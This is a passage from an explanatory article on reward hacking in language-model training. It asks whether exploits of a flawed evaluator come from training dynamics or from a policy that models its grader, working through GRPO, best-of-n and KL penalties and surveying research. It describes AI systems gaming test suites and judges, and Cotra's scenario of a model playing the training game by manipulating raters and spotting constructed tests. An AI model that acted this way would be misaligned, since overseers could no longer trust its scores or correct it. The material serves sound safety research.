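# Where knowledge of an evaluator's weaknesses sits, and which oversight measures work as a result

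## What it means for knowledge of an evaluator's weaknesses to sit in the policy or in the optimization

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by scoring their outputs. An evaluator gives each output a number, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use this method to teach programming, mathematics and much of the models' general helpfulness. A well-known weakness is that the score is a stand-in for what the developers want, so a system can earn high scores with bad work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

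When a trained system exploits its evaluator's blind spots, information about them has somehow entered the system. Training may have kept whatever happened to score well, or the system may have a model of its evaluator and use it to choose what to produce. People who work on oversight often recommend different remedies for the two cases, so the distinction should be exact.

### A coding model and five tests

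Suppose a developer trains a language model to write short programs, and one task asks for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The rule has an exception that programmers forget. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The developer grades each function by testing it on 1996, 2000, 2019, 2023 and 2024. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all five tests.

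The policy is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The evaluator here is the test suite, but in other settings it might be a person, an AI judge, or a reward model, a second network that learns to imitate human ratings. The proxy reward is the score that training uses, here 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The gold reward is the score a correct evaluation would give. The divide-by-four function has a proxy reward of 1 and a gold reward of 0. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference as Δ = r* − r̃, gold minus proxy, which is −1 here.

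An exploit is any output with high proxy reward and low gold reward. It need not be intentional, since a programmer who forgot that 1900 was not a leap year would write the same divide-by-four function. How weak an evaluator is depends on the kind of error. This suite accepts every divide-by-four function, so its false-acceptance rate for that error is 100%, but it never accepts a function that answers "yes" to every year, because such a function fails the test for 2019.

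Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a gap between two reward functions can do damage. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

so that moving from π to π′ raises the score and makes the work worse. Their illustration is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but whose score counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1. Cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. They prove that, across all possible randomized policies, a pair of reward functions escapes this problem only if one of them is constant and therefore rates every policy the same. The definition is a conservative one, as they acknowledge. It asks whether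 a bad pair of policies exists, and leaves open whether training would ever move from one to the other.

Hackability is therefore a relation between two reward functions, and whether it holds does not depend on what the policies represent internally. Finding that a test suite is exploitable, or even catching a policy exploiting it, does not establish how the policy came to do so.

### What the weights can hold

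Knowledge in the optimization sometimes sits outside the model. If the developer samples sixteen programs from a fixed model and keeps the one with the best score, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) never change, and the higher score comes entirely from the selection step.

After reinforcement learning, by contrast, the developer can delete the test suite and the training code, and the model will still write divide-by-four functions, because every exploit it learned is in the weights. "Knowledge in the optimization process" is shorthand for the case where these exploits are habits that training kept because they scored well, and the policy has no prediction of the evaluator. "Knowledge in the policy" means that the policy represents what the evaluator accepts and can use this to choose its outputs. On the leap-year task, the two policies might produce identical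 functions.

Saying that a policy "knows" about an exploit runs together four separate things, and the leap-year task shows how they come apart.

Before any evaluator scores its output, a language model is pretrained to predict large amounts of existing text and code. If much of that code omits the century rule, the model may write the divide-by-four function in, say, 30 of every 100 attempts. This rate is its prior propensity, and the test suite has no effect on it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes such a starting point in its definition of reward hacking. Under that definition, a policy optimized for the proxy is reward hacking when its true reward falls below that of a base policy chosen for comparison. A model that wrote the wrong function in 30 of 100 attempts both before and after this optimization would not be reward hacking.

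Training turns a propensity into a habit. In the same invented example, the other 70 attempts aim at the full rule, which takes more code, so 20 of them contain a mistake and fail. Eighty attempts pass, 30 with the short rule and 50 with the full one. If training sets each approach's share in proportion to its passes, and the rate of mistakes stays the same, the short rule's share rises from 30% to 37.5% after one round and to about 54% after three. By then the pass rate has risen from 80% to 87%, while the share of correct functions has fallen from 50% to 33%. This is reward hacking by the *Correlated Proxies* definition. It requires only that the short rule fail less often than the full one, so the model need not represent a test, a grader or a score.

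A prediction of the evaluator is more general. A policy has one if it can work out whether the evaluator would accept outputs the policy has never tried. A policy that represents that these tests cover only 1996 to 2024 could infer that mistakes about the nineteenth century will go unnoticed in a weekday calculator too.

Even then, the policy must also be disposed to act on the prediction. It could correctly predict that the short rule would pass and still write the full rule, just as a person can know that nobody checks tickets and still buy one.

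An experiment with open-weight models shows that a model can get better at exploiting flawed evaluators without becoming more likely to do so unasked. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed verifier, plus a secure one for comparison. The researchers trained models further on one set of exploits, then measured how often the models used exploits held out of that training. Qwen models used the held-out exploits significantly more often only when the prompt explicitly asked for them, while GPT-OSS models used them more often whether or not the prompt asked. This doesn't show that the Qwen models held an unused prediction of the evaluator, since a model asked to find a flaw may work it out on the spot.

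A policy that tries to please its grader but is wrong about what the grader likes will produce work that neither scores well nor serves the user. OpenAI measures reward-seeking by changing what a model believes its grader rewards, because a reward-seeker's behaviour should change with that belief.

### Where the distinction comes from

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. A model within the system predicts what the security camera will show. The developers add a second component, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on easy cases, where people can be confident of the right answer.

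Two different reporters would do perfectly on those cases. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" uses only the planned actions and the camera footage to predict what a person who saw them would believe. When people judge correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so the training loss is the same for both. If a plan swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

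The human simulator predicts the evaluator and has a built-in disposition to act on that prediction. Christiano and his co-authors also point out that when the people who label the training data make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces those mistakes and so gets a lower loss than a policy that reports the truth. An evaluator's errors can therefore favour a policy that models the evaluator over a truthful one, as well as leave room for exploits.

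According to a widely read argument from 2022, however, reinforcement learning does not by its nature produce systems that pursue reward. When an output scores well, the update strengthens the computations that led to it. If those computations concerned the task, the update strengthens task-related computation. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already there and contributed to the result. Training does select for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies high reward, so this selection is weak evidence that a system will pursue reward. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that spend their lives thinking about it.

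This argument had a gap, which its proponent later conceded. It applies to a policy that starts out ignorant of reward, but language models have already been trained on text about reward, graders and reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins, so there are existing ideas about reward that it can strengthen. The argument still supports the narrower point that an exploit, by itself, is poor evidence that a policy is pursuing reward.

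Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, describes a policy that has knowledge of its evaluators' weaknesses. In the scenario, an imaginary company uses human feedback to train a model named Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks. Alex comes to understand its own training, including the psychology of the people who rate it. Cotra argues that training would then push Alex to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as desirable as possible while knowingly disregarding its developers' intentions whenever they conflict with maximizing reward.

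Cotra considers the obvious countermeasures, including more thoughtful raters, and expects them to make everyday behaviour much safer. But she argues that they would only change what Alex has an incentive to do. With better raters, the incentive would be to manipulate those raters. If developers constructed situations that tempt Alex to misbehave, it would be to work out which situations were constructed. Her reasoning is careful, but it depends on the premise that training pushes a capable policy towards maximizing expected reward, which the reinforcement argument disputes.

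By the summer of 2026, frontier models had gone to surprising lengths to score well in some tests, yet many people who used the same models every day for programming saw little of this behaviour. One proposal that August separated "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" by how each responds to new evidence in the conversation. A reflex stays the same, while a policy that flexibly pursues reward looks for another route to a high score when one closes. Verbal tics are an everyday example of a reflex. If you tell a model that a certain rhetorical flourish irritates you, it may explain accurately why the flourish fails on you and then, out of habit, use it again a paragraph later, even though it can predict your reaction.

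The proposal also included the empirical claim that nearly all the misbehaviour people meet in ordinary use is reflex, and that pursuit shows up when a task looks like a graded exercise. This claim rested largely on one heavy user's experience, and other heavy users reported that models cut corners fairly regularly, especially on long unsupervised jobs. Some also doubted the distinction between reflex and pursuit, because as training becomes more varied, a reflex may come to depend on more and more features of the situation, until it is hard to say how it differs from pursuit.

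The most interesting reply for oversight attributed the difference to the grader. It suggested that much of a coding model's helpful everyday behaviour probably comes from reinforcement learning too, but with complicated rubrics and realistic prompts that make it hard for the policy to guess what the grader is looking for. At one end of the resulting spectrum, the policy can guess the reward and pursues it as hard as it can. At the other, its best guess is that the reward tracks what the user wants, so the easiest way to score well is to do the job. This was a conjecture about how laboratories train their models, with no experiment to support it. If it is right, a policy can predict its evaluator, act on the prediction, and behave well as a result.

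### The claim to test

A rule of thumb for choosing oversight follows from these arguments. Limits on optimization and better evaluators are enough if training merely kept behavior that scored well. If the policy predicts how its evaluator will score it, overseers also need monitoring (a second system that checks the policy's actions or written reasoning for signs of exploitation) or interpretability (methods that read its internal activations).

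Each half has a plausible mechanism. The policy learned the divide-by-four habit through the score, so changing the score should remove it. If a test for 1900 is added, the short rule scores 0 and becomes less common with further training. If training stops sooner, the short rule stays nearer to its original 30%. If a policy represents the test suite, however, it learns from the new test only that the suite now covers 1900. It writes the full rule from then on, but can still take shortcuts in cases the tests don't cover. Wang and colleagues describe such a "phase transition", at which a policy stops treating its evaluator as a fixed constraint and begins to model it as something to manipulate. They present this as part of a hypothesis meant to unify many results, and it doesn't establish that a better evaluator can't correct a policy that has made the transition.

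Either half of the rule of thumb could be wrong. Better evaluators might not be enough even against a policy that acts purely from habit, if training turns up new exploits faster than developers can write tests for them. Limits on optimization might work equally well whether or not the policy predicts its evaluator, because the usual limit, a KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, whatever the reason for the move. One model may also rely on habit for some tasks and on predicting the evaluator for others, so neither case would describe the whole model.

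The conjecture about hard-to-guess graders implies that a better evaluator can work even on a policy that models its evaluator, so long as the policy cannot find the errors that remain. Cotra allows for this in principle: straightforward honesty would do as well as playing the training game if training contained no situation in which the policy could realize that dishonesty would be rewarded. But Cotra doubts that ordinary safety measures would meet that condition. Experiments can measure to what extent a real policy can find its evaluator's remaining errors, and how soon it finds new ones after the evaluator changes.

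## How optimization finds exploits without a policy that understands the evaluator

Training can find an evaluator's errors even when the policy isn't searching for them, and a single training step is enough to show how. This example uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. Developers of open reasoning models commonly use GRPO or a close variant.

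### One training step

Suppose the policy attempts the leap-year task eight times. One program implements the full rule, one checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, and the other six contain mistakes that the tests catch. The test suite gives a score of 1 to the full rule and to the short rule, and 0 to everything else. GRPO then converts each score r_i into a group-normalized advantage, which measures how a program did compared with the rest of its group:

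A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each of the two passing programs has an advantage of 1.62 and each of the six failing ones has an advantage of −0.54.

Next, the training procedure changes the weights. To a first approximation, as *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) sets out, they move in the direction

g = Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x)

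where x is the task and y_i is one of the programs. The term ∇ log π(y_i | x) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that program more likely. A positive advantage pushes the weights that way and a negative one pushes them back. Since the full rule and the short rule have the same advantage, training reinforces both.

The evaluator contributes only eight numbers to this calculation. The policy finishes writing the programs before the tests run, and the update doesn't include the years in the tests or the reason a program passed. If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

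The training procedure cannot recognize the exploit either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check supplies the score. If the check accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, the complete record of training, with every prompt, answer, score and gradient, has the same probability distribution as it would if all the accepted answers were correct. A program that reads only this record therefore cannot tell whether it contains any exploits.

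### How an exploit spreads

In an idealized case without noise, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows, GRPO is a form of natural selection. Sort the possible answers into types, and write p_k for the share of type k and A_k for its advantage. In the simplest version, the share changes at the rate

p_k × (A_k − Ā)

where Ā is the average advantage over all the answers the policy currently gives. Types that do better than average spread, and the rest shrink. Biologists use the same equation for variants in a population. Dark moths became common in industrial England because birds overlooked them on sooty trees, though nothing in a moth represents what a bird can see.

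In the invented leap-year example, three rounds of training raised the short rule's share of the programs that passed from 37.5% to 62%. Moya and colleagues study this share, which they write as q, and show that its growth can feed on itself. If p is the pass rate, the log-odds that a passing answer is an exploit change at the rate

p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

Each s is the average direction in weight space that makes one group of answers more likely: exploits (H), correct answers (G) or rejected answers (N). The second term in the brackets is never negative, and with the directions held fixed, it grows with q. The policy generates its own training examples, so training pushes harder towards exploits when more of the rewarded examples are exploits.

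The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive when the quality that distinguishes correct answers from rejected ones is even stronger in exploits. Brevity might be such a quality on the leap-year task, if shorter programs contain fewer mistakes and the short rule is the shortest program. Learning to write concise code would then spread the exploit. A large enough negative term reverses the exploit's growth. The result describes one moment in training, as Moya and colleagues note, so an exploit that is spreading now may stop later.

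This kind of selection can build only on consistent errors. If an evaluator accepted wrong programs at random, no feature of those programs would earn an above-average score, so training would have nothing to accumulate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of evaluator errors and found that random ones mostly slow learning. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Errors that depend on some property of the answer are more dangerous, because the policy can come to produce that property more often.

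### Predicting which exploit spreads first

An exploit can spread only if the policy sometimes produces it and the evaluator sometimes accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × propensity × false-acceptance rate

Exposure is the number of rewarded exploits to expect in each step at the start of training. Suppose a run has 256 responses per step and two exploits. The policy produces the common exploit in 4% of its responses, and the evaluator accepts it 60% of the time, which gives 256 × 0.04 × 0.60 = 6.1 rewarded exploits per step. The policy produces the rare exploit in only 0.3% of its responses, but the evaluator accepts it 90% of the time, which gives 256 × 0.003 × 0.90 = 0.7. The common exploit therefore has almost nine times the exposure of the rare one, although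 someone who audited only the evaluator would worry about the rare one.

Exposure also roughly predicts when an exploit will take hold. In the study's main runs, exploits took hold after being rewarded between 234 and 804 times. The researchers fitted a line relating exposure to the step at which this happened. The line gives about step 43 for the common exploit and about step 410 for the rare one, although the rare exploit's exposure is well below that of any exploit that took hold, so the second figure is an extrapolation.

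To test the formula, Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 families of exploit, 13 of which they took from Huang, Zeng and colleagues' *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). Each exploit is an answer with no real mathematics, such as meaningless text or a bare claim to be correct. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each exploit on 471 problems, and how often the starting policy produced it.

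Without intervention, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled responses fell into one of the 14 exploit families, so the researchers raised the propensities by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the model. An exploit's propensity thus changed from one version to the next, while its false-acceptance rate with a given judge stayed the same. Because the two rates might rise and fall together outside a laboratory, varying only one makes the experiment a test of cause and effect.

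The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Three were controls with no added exploits. An exploit was counted as taking hold when the rate of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. At least one exploit took hold in 12 runs, and the first to do so always had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-acceptance rate and propensity. That exploit had the highest false-acceptance rate in 6 of the 12 runs, the highest propensity in 2, and neither in 5.

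The formula's advantage over the false-acceptance rate alone is smaller on the easier question of which exploits take hold at all. In the runs with the four main judges, exposure ranks a randomly chosen exploit that took hold above a randomly chosen one that didn't 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-acceptance rate. A developer who knows the evaluator's weak spots therefore already knows a good deal about what might go wrong, and propensity is most useful for predicting which problem will come first.

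In six further runs, only two exploits were added to the fine-tuning data, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. In one of these runs, the policy produced the first exploit in 2.1% of responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, compared with 0.6% and 90% for the second. The more common exploit took hold first, at step 60, as its exposure predicted. Exposure correctly predicted which exploit would take hold first in all six runs, and in three of another four where the researchers blocked one exploit with a rule and recorded a new prediction before training.

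### Why easy problems were safe

None of the 12 runs on easy problems ended in exploitation, even though some exploits there had exposures as high as 9.4. The group-normalized advantage explains much of this. If the evaluator accepts a fraction q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. Because few answers in a group were accepted on hard problems, an accepted answer, including a successful exploit, had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 there, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy problems.

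There is a second effect, which exposure misses because it counts rewards and ignores rejections. The common exploit in the worked example passes 60% of the time. On hard problems that is far better than the average answer. On easy problems it is slightly worse than average, so training would make the exploit rarer even while it collected six rewards a step. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that takes this into account:

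propensity × (false-acceptance rate − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. It ranked pairs of exploits correctly 99.3% of the time. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference between them.

### How a second exploit takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit but can mispredict later ones. A second exploit took hold in six of the study's runs, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

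Suppose the common exploit from the worked example spreads until it fills nearly every group. The average acceptance rate is then close to 60%, so the common exploit no longer beats the average. An exploit that passes 90% of the time does beat it, and can now spread if the policy still produces it occasionally. In one run, the policy had stopped producing the exploit with the higher acceptance rate by then, and the common one remained.

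Selection among the policy's existing habits is enough to produce such a switch. A developer who watched only the policy's outputs might mistake it for strategy, as if the model had tried one trick and then moved on to a better one.

### How far the result carries

The study's main weakness is that the researchers had to add the exploits to the fine-tuning data. Added exploits made up about a quarter of that data in the main runs, and 3% to 3.8% in the six runs with two exploits. The control runs showed no exploitation. Larger models might also find exploits outside the 14 families, which the audit would not cover.

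Low propensity may also explain a negative result from EleutherAI, which tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen models. The models learned to exploit flawed tests very slowly unless they were prompted to do so. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure evaluators' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent exploits were buggy but genuine attempts at the task that passed because the tests were incomplete, like the divide-by-four function.

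An experiment with planted errors independently supports the role of propensity. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, using an evaluator that also accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. The outcome depended on how often the model used the phrase at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers made performance collapse if they were common and died out if they were rare. Rare phrases that tended to accompany right answers could still spread, because training reinforced them along with the correct work. Exposure would underrate an exploit that spreads this way.

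Egashira and colleagues also found that an evaluator with a lower error rate can do more damage. One evaluator accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct value on either side. Another accepted them on only one side, so it let through fewer wrong answers, but it led to worse results because one-sided errors push training in a consistent direction.

Accepted errors do not always do much harm. Gupta and Joshi tabulate an experiment by Zhang in which ordinary gaps in unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines gaps of this kind, that is, gaps that no researcher planted and that come with a test suite already in use.

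### Search outside the policy

Selection can also find exploits without any training. The earlier example, keeping the best-scoring of sixteen programs from a fixed model, is best-of-n sampling with n = 16. If the chosen answer is an exploit, the selector picked it out, and a developer who stops using the selector gets the old mixture of answers back.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the chance of a rare exploit appearing among the selector's samples depends on how often the policy produces it and on the number of samples, n. If the policy produces an exploit in 0.3% of its answers, the chance of at least one appearing is about 5% among 16 samples and about 95% among 1,000.

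When a test suite only passes or fails programs, many of them tie. In the leap-year task, 30 of every 100 programs use the short rule and 50 are correct. A selector that breaks ties at random therefore returns the short rule at most 37.5% of the time, however many programs it samples. The short rule has the same share after one round of training in the invented example. Later rounds go further, because each starts from the policy that the previous one produced.

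A reward model gives finer scores, which makes a large n riskier. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-scoring answer among many tends to be one that the reward model overrates. They prove that, under common conditions, the gold reward either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. In the typical harmful case, it rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

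Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the gold standard, trained smaller proxy models to imitate it, and selected answers by the proxies' scores. A curve they fitted to results with up to 1,000 samples also predicted results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning against the same kind of proxy also raised the gold score and then lowered it. The relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods, although only reinforcement learning changed the policy.

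More recent work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that larger values of n increasingly favoured actions with overoptimistic scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fitted one law to both best-of-n and a method that shifts the policy's probabilities towards high scores. Their results closely match a very simple model in which someone picks from a series of random numbers using noisy comparisons, and nothing represents an evaluator.

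Random errors affect selection and training differently. In an experiment with a small model, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that a 10% rate of random errors removed 43% of the possible gain from best-of-n but had no measurable effect on reinforcement learning. Training averages over many scored answers, whereas best-of-n relies only on the top-scoring one. The two results come from different sets of problems, so the finding that best-of-n lost more is more reliable than the size of the difference.

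Knowledge of an exploit can also end up in a prompt. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic procedure revised a model's instructions, but not its weights, to raise an AI judge's score. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary and raised the pass rate on one criterion from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports that even simple search programs can uncover such weaknesses, based on tests with flawed evaluators for mathematics, code and the use of software tools.

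### What a correct forecast leaves open

The exposure formula defines propensity as how often a policy is measured to produce an exploit, regardless of the cause. Suppose two policies each give the same empty answer 4% of the time. One learned the habit from its training data. The other gives that answer only when it works out that the judge will probably accept it, which happens in 4% of attempts. With the same judge, both have an exposure of 6.1, and a forecast that this exploit will take hold first could be right about both.

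The training step would assign the same advantages too, but in the second policy it could also reinforce the reasoning about the judge, which might then turn up in other tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes training as selecting patterns of thought by the behaviour they cause, so several motivations can fit the same rewards equally well. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that policies that behave almost identically in training can behave very differently once people use them. It also concedes that the model leaves out how an AI system's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

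In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) treat an AI system as if it maximized a mixture of the evaluator's priorities and the developer's, and use this to predict which aspects of quality it will neglect. Their theory requires only that the system's behaviour fit this description, and they deliberately make no claim about what it computes.

Lyu and colleagues showed that a policy can learn to exploit a judge without advance knowledge of it. They added the exploits before the policy was exposed to any judge, then trained copies of that same starting policy against different judges, so its initial propensities could not have reflected which judge would grade it. One judge accepted a particular empty answer on 63% of problems and another on 13%. On hard problems, policies came to exploit the more lenient judge in all three runs and the other judge in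 one of three.

A frontier model that has read about graders and reward hacking is harder to interpret. Its tendency to produce an exploit might come from a habit learned in pretraining, a guess about how its work will be scored, or both. Sampling its answers before training shows how often it produces the exploit, but not how much of that comes from guessing about the scoring.

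## Limiting optimization with KL penalties and early stopping

An exploit that starts out rare does little harm until it becomes common, and it cannot become common unless the policy moves away from the model it started as. Developers can therefore limit exploits without knowing what they are, by limiting how far the policy moves. A KL penalty reduces the policy's reward as it diverges from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Early stopping ends training before the policy moves too far.

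### What the penalty charges for

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. For each output the policy writes, divide the policy's probability of writing it by the reference model's, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the policy's outputs:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

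The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model give every output the same probability, and large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would rarely write. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If a policy always gives the same answer, its KL divergence is 4.6 nats when the reference model gives that answer 1% of the time, and 20.7 nats when the reference model gives it one time in a billion.

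The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where β is the price of one nat. Training programs often spread this charge over the output, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, while the reward arrives only at the end.

The objective has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use as their starting point:

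π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the proxy reward, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends only on the proxy reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, states the same result as the odds between two outputs, which equal the reference model's odds times exp(difference in reward / β).

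### Which exploits the penalty stops

Suppose β is 0.1, and an exploit scores 1 on a task where everything else the model writes scores 0. Since exp(1/0.1) is about 22,000, the exploit's odds rise about 22,000-fold. How often the model ends up using the exploit depends heavily on how common it was to begin with.

| Exploit's rate in the reference model | Charge for always producing it | Share of outputs at the optimum |
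|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.46 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 22,000 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1.38 | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 2.07 | 0.002% |

The exploit gains 1 point of reward, so switching to it increases the penalized reward when the KL penalty for switching is below 1. The penalty stops exploits that optimization would have to discover, but does very little to prevent those the reference model already tends to produce.

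A larger KL penalty limits the exploit but also holds back correct work. With β at 0.6, the exploit that the reference model uses 1% of the time reaches only about 5% of outputs. On another task, suppose the only method that earns the reward is a correct one that the reference model uses 10% of the time. That method would reach 37% of outputs with β at 0.6, compared with more than 99.9% with β at 0.1.

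The calculation uses only the exploit's score and its propensity. Like the exposure formula, it gives the same result whether the propensity comes from habit or from a guess about the grader.

Predicting the evaluator can still matter, because it can change the model's propensity to exploit it. A model writing from habit might hit an unusual gap in a new test suite one time in a billion. Suppose that another model, in 1% of its attempts, considers what the tests cover and then writes something that fits the gap. That model starts with a 1% chance of using this exploit, and the same chance of using whatever exploit the next test suite allows. The penalty would stop the first model but not the second. This follows from the formula, provided that the reference model already reasons this way.

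### Where training actually ends up

In the leap-year example, divide-by-four programs and correct programs both score 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Their ratio stays at 30 to 50, and divide-by-four programs make up 37.5% of passing programs at any β. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) describe training at this optimum as a filter that raises the share of accepted answers without changing the mixture of right and wrong ones among them.

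Real training differs from the filter because one set of weights produces the answers to every problem. Li and colleagues studied this with a very small model that multiplies single digits. With only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the evaluator accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

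At the start, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong, and under the filter this share would not change. When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, training reduced the share to 2.5%, because the problems that rejected the answer made it less likely on every problem. When one wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0% but varied widely between runs. With a learning rate three times as high, the share in that condition rose by 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own parameters, the share no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

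Common training methods also achieve less reward than is possible at a given KL divergence. On summarization and safety tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the maximum, while GRPO and the older reinforcement learning method PPO stayed well below it. The formula is therefore useful for understanding the direction of the penalty's effect, but it predicts the results of individual runs poorly.

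### The overoptimization curves of 2022

In their experiments with a gold reward model and smaller proxies, Gao and colleagues also measured how gold reward changes with the distance a policy has moved. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

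best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The term with a represents the gain from optimization, and the term with b represents the loss from the proxy's errors. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, gold reward under best-of-n would peak at d = 2 (4 nats) and lose all its gains by d = 4 (16 nats). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so gold reward fell more slowly with them.

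The KL penalty did not improve these curves. At a given distance from the initial model, the gold score was about the same whatever the penalty. The penalty only made a run settle earlier on the same curve, which Gao and colleagues compared to early stopping. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings. They also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and expected that the curves might break down for models that could. The overoptimization they measured, which the penalty did not fix, probably did not require a model to predict the evaluator.

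Monteiro Paes and colleagues later replaced the square-root distance with an exact result, showing that the gain in the reward being optimized equals, at the optimum, β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. They also showed that weakening the penalty exponentially increases the effect of a proxy's errors. If the proxy overrates an output by 0.5, that error alone multiplies the output's weight in the formula by 148 at β = 0.1 and by 22,000 at β = 0.05.

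The comparison with early stopping is also less general than it looked. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) stopped all their runs on a general instruction-following task early, so a penalty that only imitated early stopping should have added little. But with a 3-billion-parameter policy, adding a penalty raised the win rate against reference answers from 44.2% to 52.8%.

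They also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. In theory, several resets lead to the same optimum as a single weaker penalty. On a summarization task, however, a small model trained with resets won 78.1% of comparisons, while one trained with an ordinary penalty won 62.2%, and no fixed penalty strength matched the resets. The result can therefore depend on how the policy changes during training, as well as on how far it ends up from the starting model.

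### Tests on reasoning tasks

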